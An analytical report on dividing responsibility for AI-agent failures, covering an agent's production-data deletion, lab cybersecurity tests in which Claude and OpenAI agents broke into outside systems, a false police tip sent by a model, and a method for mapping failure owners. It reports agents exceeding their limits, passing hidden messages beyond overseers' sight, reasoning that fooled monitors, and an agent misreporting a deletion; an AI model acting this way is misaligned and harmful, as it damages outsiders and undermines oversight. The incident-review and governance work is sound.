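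PocketOS's habits may not have been unusual either. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers at an unnamed organisation who had turned off approvals because the prompts slowed them down. Their agents could also reach credentials for live databases. Two of the agents deleted tables from live systems, but these were temporary tables that the developers meant to rebuild. Since the deletions were authorised and harmless, the organisation did not count them as security incidents. The paper does not claim such arrangements are common, but it shows how a team could run the same risk as PocketOS with nothing in its incident log.

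PocketOS is mostly at fault for the backups, because the warning was clear and it could have fixed the problem itself. Railway is mostly at fault for the missing safeguard on deletion, because only Railway could put one where no agent could bypass it, and its staff had explained the danger to another customer less than two weeks before. The two companies share the fault for the token more evenly. Part of what happened was customer carelessness, but the API would have been just as dangerous for Railway's next customer even if PocketOS had been more careful.

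### What each company changed

Railway made the clearest change. It announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, that deletions through the API would also take effect only after 48 hours. Abdelwahab says that Railway now delays deleting the backups as well.

This lets customers undo a mistaken deletion, but the API still does not require confirmation, so somebody has to notice the mistake in time. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the 48 hours run out on Sunday, before most offices reopen. Railway emails a link for restoring the volume, so the customer needs to decide who reads that mailbox at weekends. The delay can also confuse people. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, from August 2026, the user meirelon described repeating a deletion several times because the volume was still visible and the success message did not mention the 48 hours.

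Tokens have changed less. Railway now tells users to choose the narrowest token that does the job, and third-party apps can connect through OAuth, which lets users approve particular permissions. But in August, another customer, dimau, asked in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* for a read-only token to give an agent. The accepted answer was that Railway had none, and that dimau could instead use written instructions, which PocketOS had also relied on, to require the agent to ask before doing anything destructive.

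In October 2025, Cursor did not recommend "Run Everything", a mode that skips approval. Two weeks after the incident, Cursor's *Agent Security* told users never to use it, though there is no evidence that PocketOS prompted the firmer wording. By August the default was an automatic review that can let some commands run without asking a person, and Cursor describes its run modes as "best-effort guardrails". According to Cursor, the agent could also still read files outside the project without approval unless the user changed the setting, so by default it could read a token left in another folder.

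Crane showed ServiceNow how PocketOS's systems had changed, but the article does not list the changes. Anthropic is not known to have changed anything in response.

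## Incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI where duties were unclear

In the PocketOS case, Anthropic supplied the model but did not choose the task. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed several incidents in which a model working on a task chosen by its developer entered an outsider's computer systems without permission or sent the outsider false information.

A developer that tests its own model is the vendor, the project team and the user at once. There are no terms of sale to divide the duties, so the developer's teams divide them among themselves, sometimes with a contractor. In these incidents, the outsiders had no part in that arrangement and no agreement with anyone about who would warn them if something went wrong.

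### A laboratory and its contractor

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well the model can break into computer systems. Contractors build some of these tests, and one contractor, Irregular, supplied environments that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that the environments were connected and that Claude models had reached the systems of three outside organisations.

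Anthropic believed that the environments were sealed and told the models so in its instructions. According to Anthropic, Irregular did not know about the open connection either. Anthropic attributes the error to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", wording that Axios adopted in a correction to *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*. But if both companies thought the environments were sealed, they shared the same mistaken belief, and the misunderstanding may have been about what Irregular was supposed to build or who would check it. Irregular told Axios that its own investigation was continuing.

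Anthropic lists several checks that would have helped. Somebody could have tested every route to the internet before the exercises began or watched the logs while they ran, and either company could have read more of the records afterwards. Whether either company had to do any of this depends on an agreement that outsiders have not seen. Each may have assumed the other was responsible, much as PocketOS and Railway each thought the other had limited what the token could do. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but that doesn't establish who should have caught the problem.

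Nobody at Anthropic was looking for such cases until OpenAI disclosed a break-in of its own on 21 July. On 23 July Anthropic began to search its records and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By 24 July it had found the three incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations. The two it could reach had noticed nothing. The earliest incident dated from April, so the evidence had been available for about three months.

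The search was also incomplete, because the AI agent Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts (records of what the models wrote and did) missed a set of them. Staff came across the missing set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation group. Those transcripts included a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

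### How the explanation changed

In July Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software around a model, and alignment is the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend. On this account, the models attacked real systems because Anthropic had told them that everything they could reach was part of a simulation.

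In September, Anthropic conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers had restarted the models from various points in the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

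Anthropic now identifies two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task. These faults supplement the July explanation, since Anthropic still believes that sealed environments would have prevented the incidents.

A model's biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested a new set of monitors on the incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the systems as simulated. A different set, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught such behaviour. If Anthropic had made the first set responsible for catching reckless models, this kind of failure would have had an assigned owner, but the monitors would still have missed the worst case.

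Anthropic had spent months before the incidents strengthening its internal security and its monitoring of coding agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. "What this work missed was evaluations", the company wrote, especially those run by third parties. It had usually reviewed only a sample of the transcripts from those evaluations, after the tests were over. It had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment for containment, and in these cases a contractor had built that environment.

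Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a list of practices. These partners should confirm that each exercise can be solved, because models are more likely to stray when it can't. Evaluators should monitor the model continuously and, if it goes out of bounds, alert a person and end the exercise. Every prompt should state which systems are in scope. The list is less precise about the check that would have prevented the four incidents. The environment's configuration "should be verified before every evaluation begins", but the list doesn't specify who should do this. The context suggests that the partner should, though a contract should name the person.

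### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The break-in that prompted Anthropic's search was at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents were in its systems from 11 to 13 July, during a cybersecurity test. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Both show that people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem since May.

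| Date | Signal | Who received it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI allowed | "An internal team" | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the messages |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert | Responders, who traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
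| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after agents overloaded an internal service | Incident responders | They rebuilt the service, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI, as a customer | It asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool raised another alert | Security staff | They began stopping the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

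The entries for 27 June and 5 July suggest that the response was not well run, because what one group of responders had discovered did not reach the people in charge. By 27 June, responders had found that agents were using the internal service as a message board. OpenAI reports that on 5 July the existence of the message board was still "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response.

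The work on 5 and 6 July was reasonable as a security repair. Staff removed the exposed credentials, blocked the weakness that the agents had used, and reported it to the software's maker. But rebuilding the service also erased the messages. Nobody with authority over the tests was asking why agents that were supposed to work separately were writing to one another. The agents had a new message board by 8 July, the day after the tests resumed.

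OpenAI explains that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". A security team can treat it as a fault in a service and repair the service, while an alignment team may never hear of it because it was recorded as a security incident. Each team can then finish its own work without anyone deciding whether the models are safe to keep running.

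OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered" an earlier response, while in its shorter account it wrote that they "should have". By writing "should", OpenAI accepts that somebody at the company ought to have acted on the signals, but it does not name a person or team.

### Why it took about a week to notice

Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported on 25 July that OpenAI had not noticed the break-in at Hugging Face until well after the threat was over. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began and seven days after it ended. By then Hugging Face had detected the break-in, announced it and contacted the FBI.

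According to CTech's version of the Reuters report, four people familiar with OpenAI's testing said that the company often runs several tests at once, and that the tests produce too much data for employees to follow in real time. An employee who was supposed to watch all of it would have owned the job in name only.

OpenAI did have monitors that scan a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of misbehaviour. Before July, they covered many training runs and most of the company's internal use of coding agents, but not the tests in this incident. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because the company had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

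A page would have helped only if its recipient had been required to act. Responders received an alert on 27 June, but the test continued. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the on-call staff in June would have needed a reason to continue the test rather than a reason to stop it, provided that OpenAI classed the alert as one of the most severe.

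OpenAI is also rewriting its response plan to specify which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, who may pause or stop a run, who tells affected outsiders and who approves a restart. These duties seem to have been unclear between May and July. Much of this was still only promised in August, when the company wrote that it "will identify with more specificity" which teams must take part. It was also still working on a way to stop a test automatically if nobody responds to the alert.

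OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review, though its report runs to 91 pages, therefore did not cover the early warnings (the late May observation and the advice of 27 June). For those decisions, the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information.

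### Telling the people affected

A developer that finds its model has entered someone else's system still has to tell the owner. The developers took very different amounts of time to do this.

| Outsider | Incident | Developer aware | Outsider told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure | From April | 24 July | 27 July (two of the three reached by 30 July) |
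| Services Australia | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Philadelphia police | 18 July | Not reported | 7 October |

Services Australia, a government agency, runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent with a task about medical spending broke into a portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent obtained both public and non-public files. OpenAI later told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

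OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions" of runs and had recorded it by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. It then took another 29 days to email the agency, Services Australia. On 26 August, fifteen days before that email, it published its plan to clarify who would coordinate notifying affected parties.

The email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, at an address for security tips from the public. Services Australia's staff checked that inbox in a "daily sweep", but they did not see the message until Friday afternoon. By the following Tuesday they had confirmed that the weakness was real. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

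The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). The dates support his criticism, since government staff account for nine of the 92 days between the breach and the news reaching his office. OpenAI could have phoned the agency's security chief, which would probably have been quicker than emailing a public inbox.

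The Philadelphia case was less serious, but almost as much time passed before the police heard of it. Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On one of them, a police website about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form saying it might have information about a case. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent the tip.

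Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had been unaware of the tip until then. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them, so the website's own check had stopped it. Fortune doesn't say when Anthropic discovered the tip, so it is unclear how much of the delay came before the discovery and how much came after. Anthropic's large search in September might not have helped, because its published result concerned cases at least as severe as the break-ins, and a false entry on a web form is much milder.

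The records of stated limits described earlier would not have included Services Australia or the Philadelphia police, since they were involved only because a model had reached their websites. When a model works on randomly chosen pages, the developer can't list the pages' owners in advance, but it can name the employee who must identify and contact the owner, and set a deadline for doing so.

### Were these simply technical faults?

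A security engineer might say that none of this needs a theory about duties, because somebody left a connection open and somebody else didn't read the logs. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, took roughly this view when he called reading agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring" in Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security specialist Jake Williams argues that OpenAI knew its agents were exploiting the internal service and failed to add monitoring, which he calls "nothing short of negligence".

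Good evidence supports this view. Anthropic itself judged that sealing the environments would have prevented all four of its incidents. OpenAI's agents also used previously unknown software weaknesses, which a clearer division of duties would not have revealed.

Others would place the fault mainly in the models. On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misunderstanding about the connection cannot explain its actions. When Anthropic recreated part of its own incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that training at OpenAI had sometimes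 rewarded models for unintended methods. Reassigning duties among employees would not by itself make a model less reckless.

Both views explain the break-ins better than the delays. An engineering error explains why a connection was open, and recklessness explains what a model did with it, but they don't explain why nobody at either company found an open connection between January and July, or why nobody noticed the results for months.

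The delays did not all have the same cause. The advice of 27 June is poor evidence of an unowned failure, because the on-call staff received the alert, considered stopping the test and decided against it. They were responsible for the decision and made a mistake, so Williams's criticism fits them well. Similarly, human reviewers in Anthropic's training had the job of checking warnings about flawed training tasks, but dismissed some correct ones as false alarms.

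The late May observation looks more like a gap in ownership. A team saw agents doing things that OpenAI had forbidden, and OpenAI is only now writing rules on when employees must escalate such behaviour. But the team may have ignored an existing rule, or reported the behaviour to someone who did nothing. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how it had handled the early signals.

It is unclear whether anyone was responsible for catching Anthropic's open connection. If the agreement with Irregular required one of the two companies to verify the environment, that company owned the check and missed the fault. If each company was relying on the other, nobody owned it. Nobody could have been watching for what a model would do in an exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no solution within bounds, because Anthropic's pre-release testing had never included one.

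The 29 days before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia are the hardest to explain as a technical fault. The breach was over and OpenAI had a record of it, so a better test environment or a better model would not have shortened the wait. Someone may have been responsible for the case, such as an employee who was verifying the finding or working through a long list of other cases. But there was no publicly known deadline for that person to write to the people affected.

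## Building a table of failure types and owners

Outsiders still cannot tell whether Anthropic or its contractor was responsible for checking that a test environment was sealed, and the two companies may not have known either. A coverage table can settle such questions before anything goes wrong. Each row is a failure type, each column is a layer of oversight, and each cell records what that layer does about that failure. Many of the entries come from the record of stated limits, and the rest come from asking people.

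### What goes in a cell

Five entries are enough.

| Entry | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Owns | The layer has accepted a duty to prevent, detect, stop or repair this failure | A named person or team that agrees |
| Checks | The layer looks for the failure without having accepted a duty to | Someone who can describe the check |
| Assumes another | The layer believes that a different layer covers the failure | An answer from the layer, naming the other one |
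| Disclaims | The layer has stated that it does not answer for the failure | The exact wording |
| Silent | The documents don't mention the failure and the layer has no answer | The date of the question |

A failure is unowned if no cell in its row is marked "owns". A contract that binds the firm without naming anyone responsible is not enough to mark a cell "owns". If a vendor tests for a fault but disclaims responsibility for it, the cell is marked "checks" and the disclaimer stays in the record.

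An "owns" entry should also specify which duty the layer has accepted: preventing the failure, noticing it, stopping it or repairing the damage. People tend to give one name for all four, so it helps to ask about each separately. For example, OpenAI had detected its agent's break-in at the Medicare portal by 12 August but took another 29 days to tell the agency.

In *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, Iyer (2026) scores detection, containment and escalation separately, each from 0 to 2. In one worked example, a team updates its model, and individual outputs vary more although the average stays the same. Another team's software relies on steady values and sometimes fails as a result. Neither team has an alarm for this, so detection scores 0. Containment scores 1, because the first team can restore the old model by hand once somebody has traced the cause. Escalation scores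 0, because the first team sees nothing abnormal and the second sees a strange input that it does not own. A manager who asked only whether the team could deal with a bad update would have been told yes.

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a party's causal contribution to a harm as the probability of the harm given what happened, minus its probability if that party's decisions had been neutral. Responsibility is proportional to this contribution, but only for parties that could reasonably have foreseen the harm. The shares add up to 1, and whatever the parties do not carry falls on the institutions around them. If two systems together pay a customer twice, and neither could have done so without the other, their suppliers have equal contributions. If neither supplier could have foreseen the double payment, all of the responsibility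 falls on the surrounding institutions.

This calculation starts from a particular harm and a record of what led to it, and Hu and colleagues accept that investigators can only approximate the contributions. Before an accident, an organisation can more simply find out who has agreed to do what.

### Choosing the rows

Listing the system's components and asking how each could fail is a useful way to choose rows, but it misses failures that occur only when the components work together. For an agent that issues refunds, the list might include the model, the payment connection, the customer database and the fraud alert.

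Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, measured one such failure in a simulated company. Five customer-service agents dealt in turn with a customer who wanted compensation and did not volunteer that other agents had already paid some. Each agent could approve up to $20 by itself, and company policy capped the total at $40 a quarter. In 47 of 60 runs, the agents together exceeded the cap although each payment was within the $20 limit, so testing each agent against its own limit would have missed the failure. All ten AI models in the experiment exceeded the cap at least once.

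An agent could break the cap even when it knew how much the customer had already received. In one run, the customer had received $40 when the billing agent read the total and paid another $10. The service recovery agent then read the new total of $50 and paid another $15. After a change to the workflow's controls, none of 20 new runs broke the cap. However, these runs used only one model, and an audit reported other possible problems in nine of them.

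Ma and colleagues' method of listing risks is also a good way to choose rows. For each kind of interaction between agents, they ask what must still be true afterwards, and each answer is a candidate row. When several agents pay the same customer, the total must stay under the cap. When one agent summarises a discussion for another, "probably acceptable" must not become "approved". When an agent asks a colleague with wider access for information, the reply must contain only what the original requester may see.

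One of the 13 risks that Ma and colleagues define closely matches an unowned failure. In this risk, a required check has no clear owner, each participant's records point to somebody else, and the case closes with a signature although nobody did the check. They exclude checks that somebody completed but got wrong. They did not simulate this risk, so their experiments do not show how common it is.

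Iyer groups failures into six clusters: security, privacy, autonomy, change, ownership, and the boundary between a team that produces AI outputs and one that uses them. The boundary cluster is the most useful for finding rows that a component list would miss. In one of its scenarios, each system's output varies within its own accepted range, but the variations build up along a chain until the last system receives a value it can't handle. If three systems each run 5% too high, which is within their ranges, the final figure is almost 16% too high. Iyer notes that no party in the chain owns this compounding.

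Iyer's clusters are more useful as a checklist than as evidence. Iyer modelled a team that builds and runs AI agents and found five poorly covered scenarios. Coverage of all five improved when Iyer added owners for three neglected areas, including the boundary, to the model. But Iyer built the model on the assumption that such teams lack those owners, and acknowledges that the finding depends on it. Iyer bases the assumption on a set of public incidents and the views of three engineering managers.

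Live tests can reveal failures that nobody would have thought to include in the table. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents misbehave on a server with real email and chat. A researcher told two agents to respond to each other's messages, and they continued for at least nine days and designed a coordination protocol that nobody had requested. One of the two also adopted rules that an outsider could edit and passed them to a third agent without being asked. The researchers looked for failures without measuring how often they occur, so these cases show only what can happen.

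### Eight rows to start with

These eight rows are a starting point for most systems. The last three cover faults in the oversight rather than in the AI system's output, so they are easy to leave out. But a broken alarm or an untrained reviewer can let many other errors through.

| Failure type | Limits that combine to produce it | Sign that reveals it | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound parts that fail together | Each supplier answers for its own product; the project team tests parts one at a time | Every log looks normal, but a total is wrong | Simulation |
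| An untested assumption at a handover | The sender calls its output an estimate; the receiver does not answer for its inputs | The two sides explain the same field differently | Incidents |
| A change after approval | The vendor may change the model; the working group answers only for what it reviewed | The version in the approval is not the one in use | Measurement and argument |
| Harm visible only across many users | Users answer for their own cases; the project team handles complaints singly; the vendor cannot see the use | Nobody can produce totals by month or by group of customers | Mostly argument |
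| Use outside the approved purpose | The vendor does not support other uses; the working group approved only one | Logs contain tasks that the application form does not mention | Live test |
| Failure of the monitoring itself | The monitor's supplier promises only its best efforts; the project team answers only for alerts it receives | A long silence, and no record of a test alarm | Incidents |
| No repair or notice for outsiders | Contracts cover only the parties; the project team repairs only software | The incident plan has no name or deadline for contacting those affected | Incidents |
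| Users' gradual loss of the skill to check | The vendor leaves checking to people; the working group does not cover training | Reviewers accept almost everything and have not done the task unaided for months | Argument |

The evidence is strongest for failures in handovers, monitoring and notice to outsiders. At one handover, Anthropic relied on an untested assumption that its contractor's environments were sealed. Iyer gives a much larger example, Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which an automated debt-recovery system treated averaged income figures as what people had earned each fortnight. The government raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people. The averaging was ordinary arithmetic, so the same failure can occur without machine learning. Ma and colleagues produced a milder version with AI agents. In 38 of 150 runs, the final email to a customer misstated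 whether the company had approved a discount or whether anyone had requested approval.

The evidence on monitoring includes the incident involving Mythos 5, which monitors at Anthropic missed. Shapira and colleagues add a simpler case, in which an agent reported deleting a confidential email that its owner could still see in the mailbox. A project team that relied on the agent's reports would have recorded the deletion as complete. The row on outsiders is based on the delays in telling Services Australia and the Philadelphia police. Iyer describes a related problem between businesses. A supplier can restore an older model after a fault, but its customers may already have sent letters or changed records based on the faulty outputs, and nobody has the job of correcting those letters and records.

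The simulated refund cap is good evidence that sound parts can fail together. The PocketOS deletion fits less well, because the overly powerful token and the old backup were weaknesses in themselves. Hu and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which add-ons each pass a safety review but break regulations in combination. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists six ways agents can fail as a group even when one organisation controls all of them. These include errors that spread from agent to agent and weaknesses that agents share because they run on similar models.

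Models do change after approval. Iyer cites a study that measured differences in the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, when OpenAI was not open about its updates. The study shows that an approval can go out of date, but claims about the harm that might follow are based mostly on argument, as with Schnurr's imaginary hospital.

A test by Shapira and colleagues supports listing use outside the approved purpose as a failure type. Their agents carried out most requests from people other than their owners if the requests looked harmless. But the agents had few restrictions, and the people making the requests were trying to cause trouble, so the test is only indirect evidence about a company whose staff slowly find new uses for an assistant.

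The argument about harm across many users is persuasive, but there is less direct evidence for it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical secretary agent that handles dozens of messages an hour. There is little point in having the agent if its owner reviews each action, but an owner who reviews only the overall pattern may not see the harm until it is done. The Dutch tax authority's scoring system is a real example of harm that lay in the pattern of decisions. Todd, in *AI Failures Happen When No One is Looking*, retells a CNBC story about a customer-service agent that approved refunds outside company policy because they led to good reviews. Nobody noticed for weeks. The account is second-hand, so it is better as an illustration than as proof.

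The last row, on lost skill, is based on *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* by Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), who call the problem capability erosion. They argue that people who hand complex work to a machine lose practice and become less able to step in when it fails. They bring together research from fields including medicine and journalism but report no measurements of their own. The row still belongs in the table because many oversight arrangements depend on a person who can recognise a wrong answer.

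### A support agent that can issue refunds

As an example, a fictional online shop sells kitchen goods and lets an AI support agent refund up to $50 without approval. Support staff take over the chats that the agent cannot finish. A vendor supplies the agent, a project team connected it to the payment and warehouse systems, and a working group approved it for refunds on returned goods. Customers also give the agent tasks, but they have no duty to check it for the shop, so the table's user column covers only the support staff.

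The shop has rewritten each of the eight general failure types as something that could happen to it.

| Failure type | Support staff (users) | Project team | Working group | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent and the older returns system both refund the same order | Assumes another (project team) | Assumes another (support staff) | Silent | Disclaims |
| The agent reads "return opened" as "goods received" | Silent | Assumes another (vendor) | Silent | Disclaims |
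| A model update makes the agent pay too readily | Silent | Owns (detect, stop) | Assumes another (project team) | Disclaims |
| The agent refuses more valid claims from customers who write poor English | Checks | Assumes another (working group) | Assumes another (vendor) | Disclaims |
| Staff use the agent to decide warranty claims | Silent | Checks | Owns (prevent) | Disclaims |
| The alert for unusual refunds stops working | Assumes another (project team) | Owns (repair) | Assumes another (project team) | Silent |
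| After the shop finds a fault, it does not tell or pay the customers it wrongly refused | Assumes another (working group) | Disclaims | Silent | Disclaims |
| Staff can no longer judge a claim without the agent | Silent | Disclaims | Assumes another (support staff) | Assumes another (support staff) |

Five of the eight rows have no "owns" entry: the double refunds, the misread return status, the unequal refusals, the customers who are never repaid and the lost skill.

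The vendor disclaims six of the eight failures, but the shop's managers can learn more from the eleven "assumes another" cells than from blaming the vendor, because each cell contains a belief that someone can compare with another column. The working group is right that the project team watches for the effects of model updates. Two layers are partly right about the alert, since the project team will repair it but has not agreed to watch for breakdowns. The other eight beliefs are wrong. For double refunds, the support staff think the software blocks a second payment, while the project team thinks the staff would see the first one in the customer's history.

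The misread return status arises at the handover of data from the warehouse system to the agent. The warehouse system records "return opened" when a customer prints a postage label, but the agent takes this to mean that the parcel has arrived. Nobody had asked the warehouse staff what the phrase meant. The project team thought the vendor's standard connection dealt with the difference, but the vendor's terms make the client responsible for checking any data it connects.

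In the row on unequal refusals, the support staff are marked "checks" because they correct any unfair refusal they see. But they see only the chats that reach them, so they miss customers who give up after the first refusal.

The owned rows also have gaps. The eight failure types have four duties each, and the layers have accepted four of the 32. The project team tests the agent after each model update and can switch it off, but nobody has agreed to recover refunds the agent pays before it is switched off. The working group must approve any new use in advance, but it has not agreed to check whether staff follow that rule. The alert is the most worrying of the three owned rows, because nobody will carry out the promised repair until somebody notices the fault.

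### Ranking what nobody owns

A shop with five unowned failures may not be able to deal with all of them this month. It can rank them by how bad the harm is, how often it happens, and whether the shop can undo it.

| Order | Unowned failure | Severity | Frequency | Can the shop undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unequal refusals | High | Unknown | Hardly; many of the customers have left |
| 2 | Lost skill | High | Rare; it matters when the agent is wrong or switched off | Slowly, with months of practice |
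| 3 | Misread return status | Medium | Weekly | Partly; some customers keep both the goods and the money |
| 4 | Customers never repaid | Medium | A few times a year | Yes, while the records last |
| 5 | Double refunds | Low | Daily | Usually |

The shop put failures that were both severe and hard to undo at the top, then sorted the rest by severity, breaking ties by frequency. It treated the unknown frequency as high until somebody had counted the refusals. The shop chose this order because it judged lasting harm to customers to be worse than a steady loss of money, though another shop might reasonably disagree.

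Multiplying scores would hide that judgment without removing it. If each question has three levels, numbered 1 to 3, lost skill gets 3 × 1 × 3 = 9 and double refunds get 1 × 3 × 1 = 3. But daily events are far more than three times as common as rare ones, so someone might number the frequency levels 1, 10 and 100 instead. Lost skill still gets 9, but double refunds now get 100, so the ranking reverses even though the failures are the same. Iyer warns against treating such levels as real quantities, because they have an order but no known spacing, although Iyer's own overall score adds three of them together.

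Real figures are better where they exist. If the shop makes three double refunds a day at $40 each, it loses about $43,800 a year. If a programmer can block them in one afternoon, the shop should do it immediately, even though the failure is last in the table. The broken alert also belongs on the list. Someone already owns its repair, so it isn't an unowned failure, but the shop may miss several of the other failures until it is fixed.

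### Mistakes that make the table look better than it is

The most common problem is a row that is too broad. If the shop had used a single row called "wrong refund decisions", the project team would have been marked "owns" because it runs tests after each update. That row would have hidden the double refunds, the misread status and the unequal refusals. To find out whether a row is too broad, the reviewer can ask the owner to describe the check, then ask whether it would catch each of several examples of the failure. If it would catch only some, the row needs splitting. Two failures that the same check would catch don't need separate rows.

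Letting one party fill in the whole table is also a mistake. The project team is the most likely to volunteer, since it knows the system best. But it would have entered its beliefs as facts, and the same three failures would have seemed covered, with the support staff listed as owners of the double refunds, the vendor as owner of the return status and the working group as owner of fair treatment.

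The people responsible for each layer should therefore fill in its column before they see the others. They can disclaim a failure or admit to an assumption, but they cannot accept a duty on someone else's behalf. If a vendor doesn't reply, the reviewer fills in its column from documents that bind the vendor and notes the source. Once the columns are combined, the most useful rows to discuss are those in which two groups have each named the other as the owner.

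Two checks in a row can also give false comfort if both depend on the same source. Shapira and colleagues sent two agents an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and warned that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. The email was false and both agents rejected it, but they confirmed their decision by asking the account it had warned them about. They then treated their agreement as added security. If an impostor had controlled the account, the second agent's check would have added nothing. A business that has one AI model review another built on similar technology may have the same problem.

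The AI system and monitoring software shouldn't have their own columns either, because they can't accept a duty or answer for neglecting it. The fraud alert belongs in the column of whoever has to read it. "The company" is too vague for a column because, although the shop may well be liable for every failure in the table, a particular person still has to phone the warehouse and ask what "return opened" means.

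## Testing whether the named owners would catch the failure

An "owns" entry in a coverage table shows that somebody has accepted a duty, but not that they could carry it out. For example, the online shop's project team agreed to detect and stop a refund agent that grants refunds too readily, but nobody has checked whether the team can do this. An owner can deal with a failure only if they can see it, are allowed to stop it and have time to do so. A person or team that doesn't meet all three conditions is a nominal owner.

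| Test | Question for the owner | Convincing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | Where would this failure show up, and do you look there? | The owner finds an example that a colleague has planted |
| Authority | What can you stop without asking anyone? | The owner has stopped the system before, or does so in a drill |
| Time | How long does one proper check take, and how many are due each week? | The hours needed fit into the hours available |

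The evidence matters more than the answers, because an owner who has never tried to stop a system may sincerely believe that they can.

### Sight

Many US hospitals use predictive models, for instance to estimate which patients will get worse. A model that works well on its developer's patients may work badly on a given hospital's, and the hospital can find out only by comparing the predictions with what happened to its own patients. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* gives the example of a model from the medical records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it scored 0.63 on a common measure of accuracy, far below the advertised performance. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't, so random guessing would score 0.5.

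Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues examined how many hospitals run such tests, using replies from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 survey. About 65% used predictive models (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*). Of those, 61% tested the models for accuracy and 44% for bias. According to Healthcare Dive, both kinds of test used the hospitals' own data. Hospitals with high operating margins and those that built their own models were more likely to test. Yet poorer hospitals have more reason to test because, as Nong points out, they tend to buy off-the-shelf models designed for patients who may be very unlike theirs.

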